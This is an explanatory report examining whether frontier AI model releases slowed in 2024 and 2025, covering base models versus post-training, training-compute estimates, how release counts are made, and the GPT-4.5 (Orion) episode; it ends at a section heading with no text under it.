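# Did frontier AI model releases slow down in 2024 and 2025? New base models, fine-tuning and product work

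## Base models, post-training and what counts as a new generation

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies make them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some years the public could follow progress by version number, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4. Late in 2024 the numbers seemed to stop rising. News reports said that bigger models were bringing smaller gains and that the next generation was late, and many readers concluded that the frontier was slowing down. Yet the same companies kept releasing new models. They could do so while the next generation was late because "a new model" can involve very different amounts of new work.

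### From base model to release

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next token (a short word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant.

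All training after that is post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on worked examples of good answers, often train it on pairs of answers with the better one marked, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training pushes it towards the attempts that scored well. A reasoning model has had a lot of reinforcement learning and writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Developers sometimes also use distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to keep much of the larger model's ability at lower cost. OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled, according to *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project tries to work out which of the company's models descend from which.

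Since a base model is just a list of numbers, a laboratory can copy it and post-train each copy differently. The big companies rarely publish these family trees. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does, and its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) sets out the whole process for one family. Here is the tree for the smaller of its two sizes, with 7 billion parameters:

```
Olmo 3 Base  (pretraining on 6 trillion tokens, then two shorter stages)
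 |
 |-- fine-tuning on reasoning examples
 |     |-- preference pairs, reinforcement learning
 |     |      = Olmo 3 Think
 |     |-- fine-tuning on instructions, preference pairs,
 |            reinforcement learning
 |            = Olmo 3 Instruct
 |
 |-- reinforcement learning only
       = four Olmo 3 RL-Zero models
       = two Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero models (more training steps)
```

That makes eight finished models from one pretraining run. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studies the same family, counts 13 by including the base model and the intermediate stages. Two of the eight have a new version number, 3.1, after more reinforcement learning. The branches also overlap. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how the Instruct model shares a round of reasoning examples with the Think model, because that round improved the Instruct model's mathematics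 and code.

Continued pretraining is hard to classify. A laboratory can take an existing base model and pretrain it further on newer data, which takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning but less than starting over. AI Futures Project would call the result effectively a new base model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, say that a model's life begins with its large pretraining run and that whatever the same company does to it afterwards is still the same model. By that standard, all eight Olmo models count as one. (Anyone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.) Both conventions are defensible, but a count of "new base models" depends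 on which one is used, so it is safest to list continued pretraining separately.

### Training compute, and generations as a clock

The size of a training run is usually given as its training compute, in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For ordinary language models there is a rule of thumb, which the Commission gives and which also appears in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research organisation that keeps the most widely used database of AI models:

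C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from two passes. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four. For the small Olmo 3 model that gives 6 × 7 billion × 6 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

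Closed laboratories don't publish P or D, so outsiders estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 312 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI estimates that big runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak. Together, these figures put GPT-4 between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range depends on the leak being accurate, which is why Epoch AI grades its own GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", allowing for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction.

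The usual compute figure covers the final training run but not the experiments that led up to it. The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. A company could therefore train a large model, never release it, and distill it into a small one, and the large model's training compute would not appear in the small model's total.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes a pattern in which each whole-number GPT used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, and argues that GPT-5 broke it. Until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, most language models also used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, so a new generation was more or less a new base model. It came with a new name, much more compute and a visible jump in ability.

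Forecasters could therefore estimate when the next generation would arrive. If a generation uses 100 times the compute of the last, its date depends on how fast companies can add compute, which forecasters can project. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, recalls that just after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people assumed a much larger and dramatically better GPT-5 would follow within a couple of years. Some expected it as early as November 2023, according to Epoch AI.

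Those dates were never very realistic, so part of the apparent delay in 2024 came from people's expectations. A hundredfold increase in two years requires tenfold growth each year, which Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer was unrealistic. He thought a hundredfold increase over three years, or slightly less than fivefold a year, might be feasible. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 2.9 years, so one that started in March 2023 would be complete around the beginning of 2026.

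The time between generations is also a weak measure of pace because each company decides when to call a model a new generation, and there is no technical rule for when it must. Epoch AI thinks the model OpenAI sold as GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

### Three measures of speed

When people say that releases slowed down, they may mean any of the following:

- the time between releases, whatever the models are built on;
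- the time between new base models;
- the rate of capability gain, meaning how much better the best available model gets in a year.

An invented laboratory shows how far these can come apart. Say it scores its best model on some fixed scale.

| | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 4, one every 6 months | 8, one every 3 months |
| New base models | 2, one every 12 months | 1, in 24 months |
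| Capability gain | 20 points, 10 a year | 20 points, 10 a year |
| Gain per release | 5 points | 2.5 points |

In the invented example, releases come twice as often and new base models half as often, while capability rises at the same rate as before. Each release is therefore half as big an improvement as it used to be (last row), and a customer who tries every new model may well conclude that progress has stalled. For real models, the closest measure to the invented scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks.

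Release dates are public and benchmark scores mostly are. The base models are the hard part.

### How outsiders guess at the base

Epoch AI's database has a field for the base model that developers fine-tuned to make each model. Epoch AI reports that this field is filled in for 709 of 3,731 models, or 19%. Some of the blanks are models trained from scratch, but outsiders usually don't know whether a big commercial model was trained from scratch or built on an earlier one, so they rely on indirect evidence.

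The best of the ordinary clues is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data. AI Futures Project argues that a reasoning model is very unlikely to share a base with a model that has a different cutoff, because it believes post-training doesn't move the date. Developers often publish cutoffs, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives 31 August 2025. But *Dated Data* (2024) measured what models knew about particular resources and found effective cutoffs drastically different from the reported ones, partly because web crawls contain material that doesn't match the crawl's date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on dated events and looks for the date after which their answers get much worse. For Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, that date matched the declared cutoff of November 2024. However, developers also train models to decline questions about anything after the declared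 date, and these refusals can look a lot like missing knowledge. A different cutoff also doesn't always mean a base trained from scratch, since continued pretraining moves the date too. And two quite different bases can share a cutoff if the company trained both on data it gathered once.

Price is weaker evidence. Bigger models cost more to run, so similar prices suggest similar sizes, but companies also set prices for business reasons. GPT-4.5 cost about 15 times as much per output token as GPT-4o, but AI Futures Project guessed that it was only about five times larger, partly because the group suspected OpenAI of pricing the model to discourage use. Output speed is also an unreliable guide to size, because it depends on the chips, on how many users' requests the company processes together and on how much it has compressed the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that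 size estimates based on price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Even a perfect estimate of size would not show whether a base model is new, because a company can train a new one of the same size as the old one.

A new tokenizer is also a good sign of a new base model. The tokenizer is the fixed scheme that cuts text into tokens, and it is difficult to swap after a model has been pretrained on its tokens. An unchanged tokenizer is only weak evidence of an old base model, because a laboratory can reuse the same tokenizer for any number of base models.

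The remaining evidence is staff statements and leaks, which can settle a question outright unless they conflict. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, December 2024), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and held it back to help improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Sonnet (quoted in Epoch AI's notes on compute estimates). The two accounts may concern different models, since Anthropic released versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both June and October 2024, or one account may be wrong.

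Researchers have been working on better tests. Li asks models about very obscure facts and checks whether two of them give the same wrong answer, which unrelated models should seldom do. He reports that this distinguishes models with shared weights from independent retrains, without access to the weights. He also uses these facts to estimate a model's size, but only to within a factor of about three either way. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives lower bounds on size from how well a model continues famous texts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests descent most directly, by comparing models' outputs. When its test declared one model a descendant of another, it was right 90 to 95% of the time, but the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far below the frontier.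 *Stemma* (2026) needs the parent model's raw next-token scores, so it suits a company checking for copies of its own model much better than it suits an outsider.

Stacking clues doesn't guarantee the right answer. Before GPT-5 came out, AI Futures Project combined cutoffs, prices and a compute budget, and its leading candidate for GPT-5 was GPT-4.5, or a new base of similar size, plus post-training. Epoch AI later concluded that OpenAI had most likely used a smaller model. (Epoch AI was working from the outside too.)

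It therefore matters how we know which base model a release uses, and this report tracks that with three labels. *Documented* means the developer has stated it publicly, as with Olmo 3. *Reported* means a news outlet or research firm learned it from people or documents inside the company, which is how the account of Claude 3.5 Opus being finished but withheld began. *Inferred* means outsiders worked it out from clues like the ones above, so it may be wrong about the company's training runs even when the evidence is strong.

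### The slowdown claim

The claim that circulated in late 2024 has two parts, and they need different evidence.

One part of the case for a slowdown is that the time between model generations was growing because very large pretraining runs had become slow and disappointing. Understanding AI summarized the evidence that December. Bloomberg had reported that an upcoming Gemini was falling short of Google's internal expectations and that the timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. The Information had reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google had not released a new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it had announced more than a year before. Patel and colleagues rejected the conclusion and wrote of "fear, uncertainty and doubt" about scaling. Both sides agreed, as Understanding AI noted,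 that Anthropic had trained a big model and not released it, but they disagreed about why.

The other part holds that companies delayed the next frontier model because they put people and chips into making existing models faster, more reliable and cheaper. This is plausible, since a chip being used for inference (running a trained model for users) can't train a new model at the same time. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the choice to Transformer as a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. But long gaps between base models don't establish that these priorities caused the delay, because the gaps would look the same if a company were waiting for a data centre.

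Post-training includes both minor adjustments to a finished model and the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Press reports often call all of it "fine-tuning", which makes it all sound minor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, found that since January 2025 capability gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. A laboratory that moved its chips from pretraining to this kind of reinforcement learning had changed its research programme, and it would be a mistake to count the move as product work.

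## How often the laboratories released models, 2023 to 2026

The complaint that new generations were late is easiest to check for OpenAI, which numbers its main models.

| Step | Dates | Gap in days | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 14 February 2019 to 28 May 2020 | 469 | 15.4 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 28 May 2020 to 14 March 2023 | 1,020 | 33.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 14 March 2023 to 7 August 2025 | 877 | 28.8 |
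| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2025 to 3 September 2026 | 392 | 12.9 |

GPT-5 took nearly five months less than GPT-4 had. When the slowdown reports came out, in November and December 2024, people had been waiting for it for only 20 or 21 months. That probably felt long because GPT-3 had followed GPT-2 after 15 months, and because some people had expected GPT-5 before the end of 2023. (Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, puts the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 29 months, but that is the length of the next gap.)

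Four gaps are too few to show a trend, and their lengths depend on how OpenAI named its models. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI originally planned to release GPT-4.5 as GPT-5. If it had done so in February 2025, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have been 23 months.

### The published counts

Counting only whole generations leaves out nearly everything OpenAI released between those dates and all of its competitors' releases. Several people have counted these other releases, using different rules.

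Segreto averaged the time between releases of flagship text and reasoning models from seven laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot), counting a family of models launched on the same day as one release. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* covers ten laboratories and uses a looser rule for what counts as a release. It lists 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025.

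| Days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Part of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto, average | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Keenable, days in the year divided by releases | 17 | 7 | 4 | |

In both counts, the gap between releases got shorter every year, so models came out more often in 2024, when the reports of a slowdown appeared, than in 2023.

The counts differ on when the biggest change came. Keenable's gap between releases fell by more than half in 2024, while Segreto's fell by a quarter that year and then halved in 2025. Segreto counted 12 releases in 2024 and Keenable counted 55, so the length of the gap in any one year depends heavily on the counting rule.

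In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), the investor Tunguz counted the models that the major laboratories released from November 2025 onwards, using the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and ranks them on its own index. Tunguz found about 20 new models a month, with no upward trend by August 2026. Jumps of three points or more in the best score on the index came about three and a half months apart.

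Only months after the slowdown reports, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) described frontier releases as becoming more frequent. In a later talk, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, one of the company's founders called claims of a slowdown in AI progress exaggerated, citing faster releases and rising scores. The scores are relevant to that argument, but release frequency alone is not, because most releases don't improve on the best available model. Of the 223 releases that Keenable counted from June 2018 to July 2026, only 27 took the outright benchmark lead.

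### One company, three counting rules

OpenAI's pace in 2024 and 2025 can look fast or slow depending on which releases are counted. The table below leaves out updates released under an existing name, "pro" modes and specialised models such as the Codex series for programmers. Including them would raise the figures in the first row further.

| Rule | 2024 | 2025 | Over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
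| Every variant | 5: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 | 14: o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o3, o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | one every 38 days |
| Flagships only | 3: GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 | 5: GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | one every 91 days |
| Whole generations only | none | 1: GPT-5 | one in two years |

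If every variant is counted, OpenAI released nearly three times as many models in 2025 as in 2024. It released no new generation in 2024, when people were still waiting for GPT-5.

The middle row depends most on judgement. One could reasonably add GPT-4.1, or remove o1-preview as an early version of o1. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Counting models by announcement date moves o3 to 2024 and makes the flagship count four in both 2024 and 2025, so it no longer shows a speed-up.

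Counting rules matter even more in 2026, because laboratories now often launch several sizes of a model together. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes one launch of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. Under Segreto's rule that is one release, but counting variants gives three. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which lists every variant, shows 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days. Counts of flagships give only six in nearly nine months of 2026.

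Counts of major releases can also include specialised models. Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop* lists GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November), GPT-5.2 (December) and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) as four major releases, though two are Codex models and only one is a whole generation. None of these rules counts base models. Jordamøn (2026), in *The AI Landscape*, describes GPT-5.5, from April 2026, as the first base model OpenAI had trained from scratch since GPT-4.5. If that is right, OpenAI put out a long run of releases between the two without a new base model.

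### What pooling does

Most of the headline figures pool several laboratories, and a pooled gap gets shorter whenever another laboratory joins. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the average gaps at each laboratory, the pooled gap G is given by:

1/G = 1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + … + 1/gₙ

If every laboratory releases a model every 60 days, the average gap between releases is 60 days with one laboratory, 30 with two and 10 with six. With six laboratories, customers see new models six times as often as with one, even though no laboratory has sped up.

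新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese article, reports in its headline that a new flagship model came out every six days on average. From the start of 2026 to 22 September, Anthropic released eight flagships and OpenAI six, or one every 19 days between them. Ten Chinese laboratories released at least 28 more, bringing the total to at least 42 in 265 days, or about one every six days. But each of the 12 laboratories released about three and a half on average, or one about every 76 days.

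The same article repeats a prediction by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, that a new model will be released every day by early 2027. Segreto projects that the industry as a whole will reach that rate around 2029 or 2030. Counted separately, Anthropic would reach it around 2031 and OpenAI in 2033, while Google would never reach it if its 2026 trend continued.

Using a fixed list of companies helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Three of Segreto's seven (xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot) were founded in 2023, so the number of active companies on the list was still growing during the first year of the count. A quality threshold also lets in new laboratories. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six laboratories had a model scoring above 50 on its index by mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. A count of models above 50 would have risen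 suddenly, partly because companies that were already releasing models had passed the threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic both released models more often in 2025, so Segreto's conclusion that the industry-wide acceleration is largely a composition effect seems too strong for that year. In Segreto's figures, OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55. Those gaps imply three or four releases per company in 2024 and about seven in 2025. The seven laboratories together went from 12 releases to 24, so OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly seven of the 12 additional releases.

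Segreto's plausible explanation is that laboratories stopped saving all their improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing smaller ones as they went. A company can only make that change once, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation. The change would also produce the pattern that confused people in 2024, with more releases, smaller steps and no new whole version number.

### Does self-improvement show up in release dates?

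In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, suggested self-improving AI as another explanation. He argued that companies whose AI can improve itself, even in a very limited way, should ship models and products faster. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) uses release dates to test whether releases slowed. It counts flagship models and major version changes from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026. Its stated rule excludes point releases, but the count includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the distinction is unclear. The last column below is the number of earlier releases divided by the two and a half years they cover.

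| | All releases | In the last four quarters | Yearly rate before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Google | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | 1.2 |

SwiftAlerts concludes that Mollick was right that two laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, are accelerating and three aren't. The numbers support this less well than they first appear to, because Anthropic and OpenAI slightly more than doubled their earlier release rates, while Google multiplied its rate by two and a half. SwiftAlerts treats Google differently because its rate stayed nearly flat through 2025 and then rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026. Segreto, however, found that Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026. With so few releases per company, one or two decisions about which to include can reverse the result.

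The zero for Meta is a mistake. SwiftAlerts and Segreto both wrote that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Muse Spark came out in April 2026. In *7/9*, mtslive describes Muse Spark 1.1, the July successor, as Meta's first major release in about three months.

Even a clear pattern wouldn't establish the cause. SwiftAlerts accepts that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same curves. It proposes a fairly modest mechanism, in which Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers use Codex in the same way. The model itself doesn't change between versions. Mollick's claim also covered products and the software built around models, which a count of models leaves out.

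The timing is a better test, and it gives Mollick little support. By Anthropic's measure, as 新智元 reports it, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. But Anthropic's average gap between releases had already halved in 2025, before Claude was leading even 1% of the work. AI tools could have contributed to that speed-up without leading the work, so the timing doesn't rule out self-improvement, but something else could have caused most of the speed-up.

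OpenAI's figures for 2026 fit the claim even less well. Before June, its AI agents worked fewer hours in total than its human staff, according to Mark Sullivan (2026) in the business magazine Fast Company. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 days for each day worked by humans. Over roughly the same period, the average gap between OpenAI's flagship releases rose from 46 days in the first half of the year to 51 in the second. A longer gap means fewer releases, although the Arabic edition of Sullivan's article, in Asharq Al-Awsat, calls this an increase in pace. A few weeks is a very short time for better research tools to affect finished models, so this is weak evidence against Mollick.

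*Recursive self-improvement from AI models*, a February 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, had made a similar argument. It described a hypothetical company whose third update of the year makes monthly updates possible. It also noted that lawyers may have to approve each release, someone has to draw up a marketing plan, and people make the final decision. If the research gets faster and those steps don't, release dates will understate the speedup.

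### New flagships and cheaper versions

Sullivan's main point is that many of the extra releases were repackaged versions of an earlier flagship, often at a different price. Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half, up to 22 September. But he found that the time between wholly new flagships had changed little during the year at either Anthropic or OpenAI.

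The releases of 22 September show what he means. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, faster and cheaper models with the advances of GPT-6 Astra, which was then less than three weeks old. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 matched its top model, Claude Fable 5.1, on most tasks. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* describes the new models as performing similarly to those earlier releases for less money.

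Sullivan gives no test for "wholly new", and outsiders can rarely be sure which base a model uses. Still, Anthropic's dates give him some support. It released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, with gaps of 57 and 60 days. The Opus releases were not accelerating, although 新智元 presents these dates as a visible acceleration. Anthropic's average gap across all models fell because it released others in between, such as Fable 5.1 on 1 September. That 26-day average is also unreliable, because it covers only the 84 days from 1 July to 22 September, so it can be based on no more than three or four releases.

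The timing of a release can also depend on things other than the pace of research. Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC told Sullivan that he doubted the laboratories were seeing the effects of real self-improvement yet. He attributed the faster releases to a better sense of what customers want and to pressure from developers of open models. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner said that laboratories time releases to protect their market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which tracks private companies, thought they had to convince investors that their spending produced a repeatable process and not a single success.

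Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that everyone was moving faster when CNBC asked him in early September 2026, and gave people's return from their summer holidays as one reason. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese report on CNBC's coverage, also quotes the head of Runpod, an AI start-up, who complained of "model fatigue" and said companies had to keep making noise. Rivals' launches come close together. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* notes that GPT-5.5 came out a week after Anthropic's latest model. A company could move a launch date in a week, but that is far too little time to train a competing model.

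Outside pressure can also delay a release. According to mtslive, GPT-5.6 had been ready for some time before its release in July 2026, but OpenAI delayed it at the US government's request.

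## GPT-4.5: the larger base model that fell short of expectations

OpenAI's delay did more than any other to start talk of a slowdown. During 2024 the company was training a model code-named Orion, which Altman expected to be a big improvement on GPT-4. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, and less than seven weeks later announced that developers would lose access to it.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), makes clear that GPT-4.5 has a new base model, describing it as the company's largest model so far and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. Anyone judging by the training cutoff could have concluded otherwise, because it is the same as GPT-4o's, as Willison (2025) noticed on launch day in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*.

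### The reports of 2024

In May 2024 Altman told staff that Orion, then in training, would likely be significantly better than the last flagship, which was a year old. The Information reported the remark that November, in an article that Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes at length. By then expectations had fallen. Orion was better than earlier models, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some researchers at OpenAI thought it wasn't reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks, and one employee said it might not beat earlier models at coding.

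Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) repeats the most quoted detail from the same report, that Orion had reached GPT-4's level after only 20% of its training. Dataconomy concluded that the remaining 80% was unlikely to add much. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the figure as a quarter instead of 20%.

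The Information attributed all of this to unnamed employees. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Orion had fallen short of expectations, and described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Altman answered on X, "There is no wall." He had given a fuller explanation at the end of October, when a Reddit user asked him about GPT-5. He wrote that OpenAI was putting o1 and its successors first, and that limited computing resources made it hard to launch many things in parallel. The Information later concluded that he was favouring reasoning models because the GPT line was improving more slowly, and it's quite possible that both explanations were true.

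On 20 December the Wall Street Journal reported that Orion was months behind schedule and over budget, with no certainty that it would work. PYMNTS's summary of the story, *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, gives a cost of about half a billion dollars for a six-month training run. According to TechSpot's summary, OpenAI had been working on Orion for 18 months, and Microsoft, its biggest investor, had expected the model in mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs. The first was slower than planned, which suggested that a full-scale run would take a very long time and cost more.

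Some people thought OpenAI was keeping Orion back on purpose. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using it to produce training data for smaller models, as SemiAnalysis said Anthropic had done with Claude 3.5 Opus. Understanding AI doubted this. It argued that OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, so it clearly believed some customers would pay a lot for a better model, and it would have sold them Orion if Orion had been dramatically better. OpenAI did sell them Orion two months later, so it had not decided to keep the model private, though it may also have used it to train smaller ones.

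### The training run

OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.5's training run. Epoch AI estimates that it used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024 and ending in September. The chip estimate comes partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona.

Those dates help to explain the delay. The successful run started in May and lasted at least 90 days, so when it began, OpenAI could no longer meet Microsoft's mid-year date. About five more months passed between the end of that run and the launch. Some of that time must have gone on post-training and safety tests, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

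Epoch AI assumes a price of $1.50 to $3 for an hour on one H100. Taking the middle of each range gives

70,000 chips × 128 days × 24 hours × $2.25 ≈ $480 million

which is close to the Journal's half a billion. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since the lowest values together give $130 million and the highest $1.2 billion.

The midpoints of the same ranges give a rough estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5's training compute, if the run achieved 40% of an H100's peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 12 times as much. Taking the ends of the ranges and 30 to 50% of peak speed gives a multiple between 4 and 28.

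After the launch, OpenAI published a conversation with members of the GPT-4.5 team, and Lockwood transcribed long passages of it. Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and that no single cluster had enough compute for it. OpenAI therefore had to spread the run over several clusters, which meant changing the software it had used for GPT-4. One speaker recalled that the estimated time to completion kept shifting, from about two years to something tangible, and that the mood changed once the team fixed a few problems and performance jumped. This fits the Journal's account of slow training, although the Journal may have been describing an earlier run.

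### Results, price and withdrawal

OpenAI published the following scores when it launched GPT-4.5. GPT-4o was its standard chat model, and o3-mini was a small reasoning model, run here at its highest reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
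| MMMU (questions with images) | 74.4% | 69.1% | not given |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, including both programming tests. The employee who doubted its coding ability in November therefore either was wrong about the finished model or had tested an unfinished one. GPT-4.5 improved most clearly on factual knowledge. It correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63% of comparisons, a fairly modest margin for a much larger model.

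The comparison with o3-mini was embarrassing, because that small, cheap model did far better at mathematics and repairing software. OpenAI seemed unsure how to describe GPT-4.5. Altman warned that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks". On launch day, OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), stated that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" and that it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI deleted the first statement within hours, Kahn reported in Fortune (*OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, 2025). METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, tested an earlier version and placed it between GPT-4o and o1. That version could complete tasks of around 30 minutes half the time.

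None of these tests compares GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4, the comparison people had in mind while waiting for the next generation. OpenAI had spent two years improving its models by other means, and GPT-4o already contained much of that work. tmychow thinks this is the main reason GPT-4.5 disappointed people. Customers in 2023 had gone from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one step, but by 2025 they had seen GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models.

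GPT-4.5's price made its gains harder to appreciate. According to Willison, developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times the GPT-4o prices of $2.50 and $10. (Lockwood's ratios of 15 and 10 are smaller because they use a more expensive version of GPT-4o.) Even o1 cost only $15 and $60. In November, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* noted a warning from The Information's sources that Orion might cost more to run than earlier models. OpenAI confirmed this, calling GPT-4.5 very large and compute-intensive, and said at launch that it might not offer the model to developers in the long term. ChatGPT's ordinary paying users had to wait another week because the company was short of computing capacity.

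When OpenAI (2025) launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it announced that on 14 July it would turn off GPT-4.5 in its API, the service through which developers build on its models. It said this was because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost and with less delay. Developers had GPT-4.5 for four and a half months. The model stayed available in ChatGPT at the time, an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat (*OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API*, 2025).

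GPT-4.5 fell short partly because it was poor value for money. Even the best model of its kind can be a poor product if another model does most of the same jobs for a small fraction of the price.

### Was Orion meant to be GPT-5?

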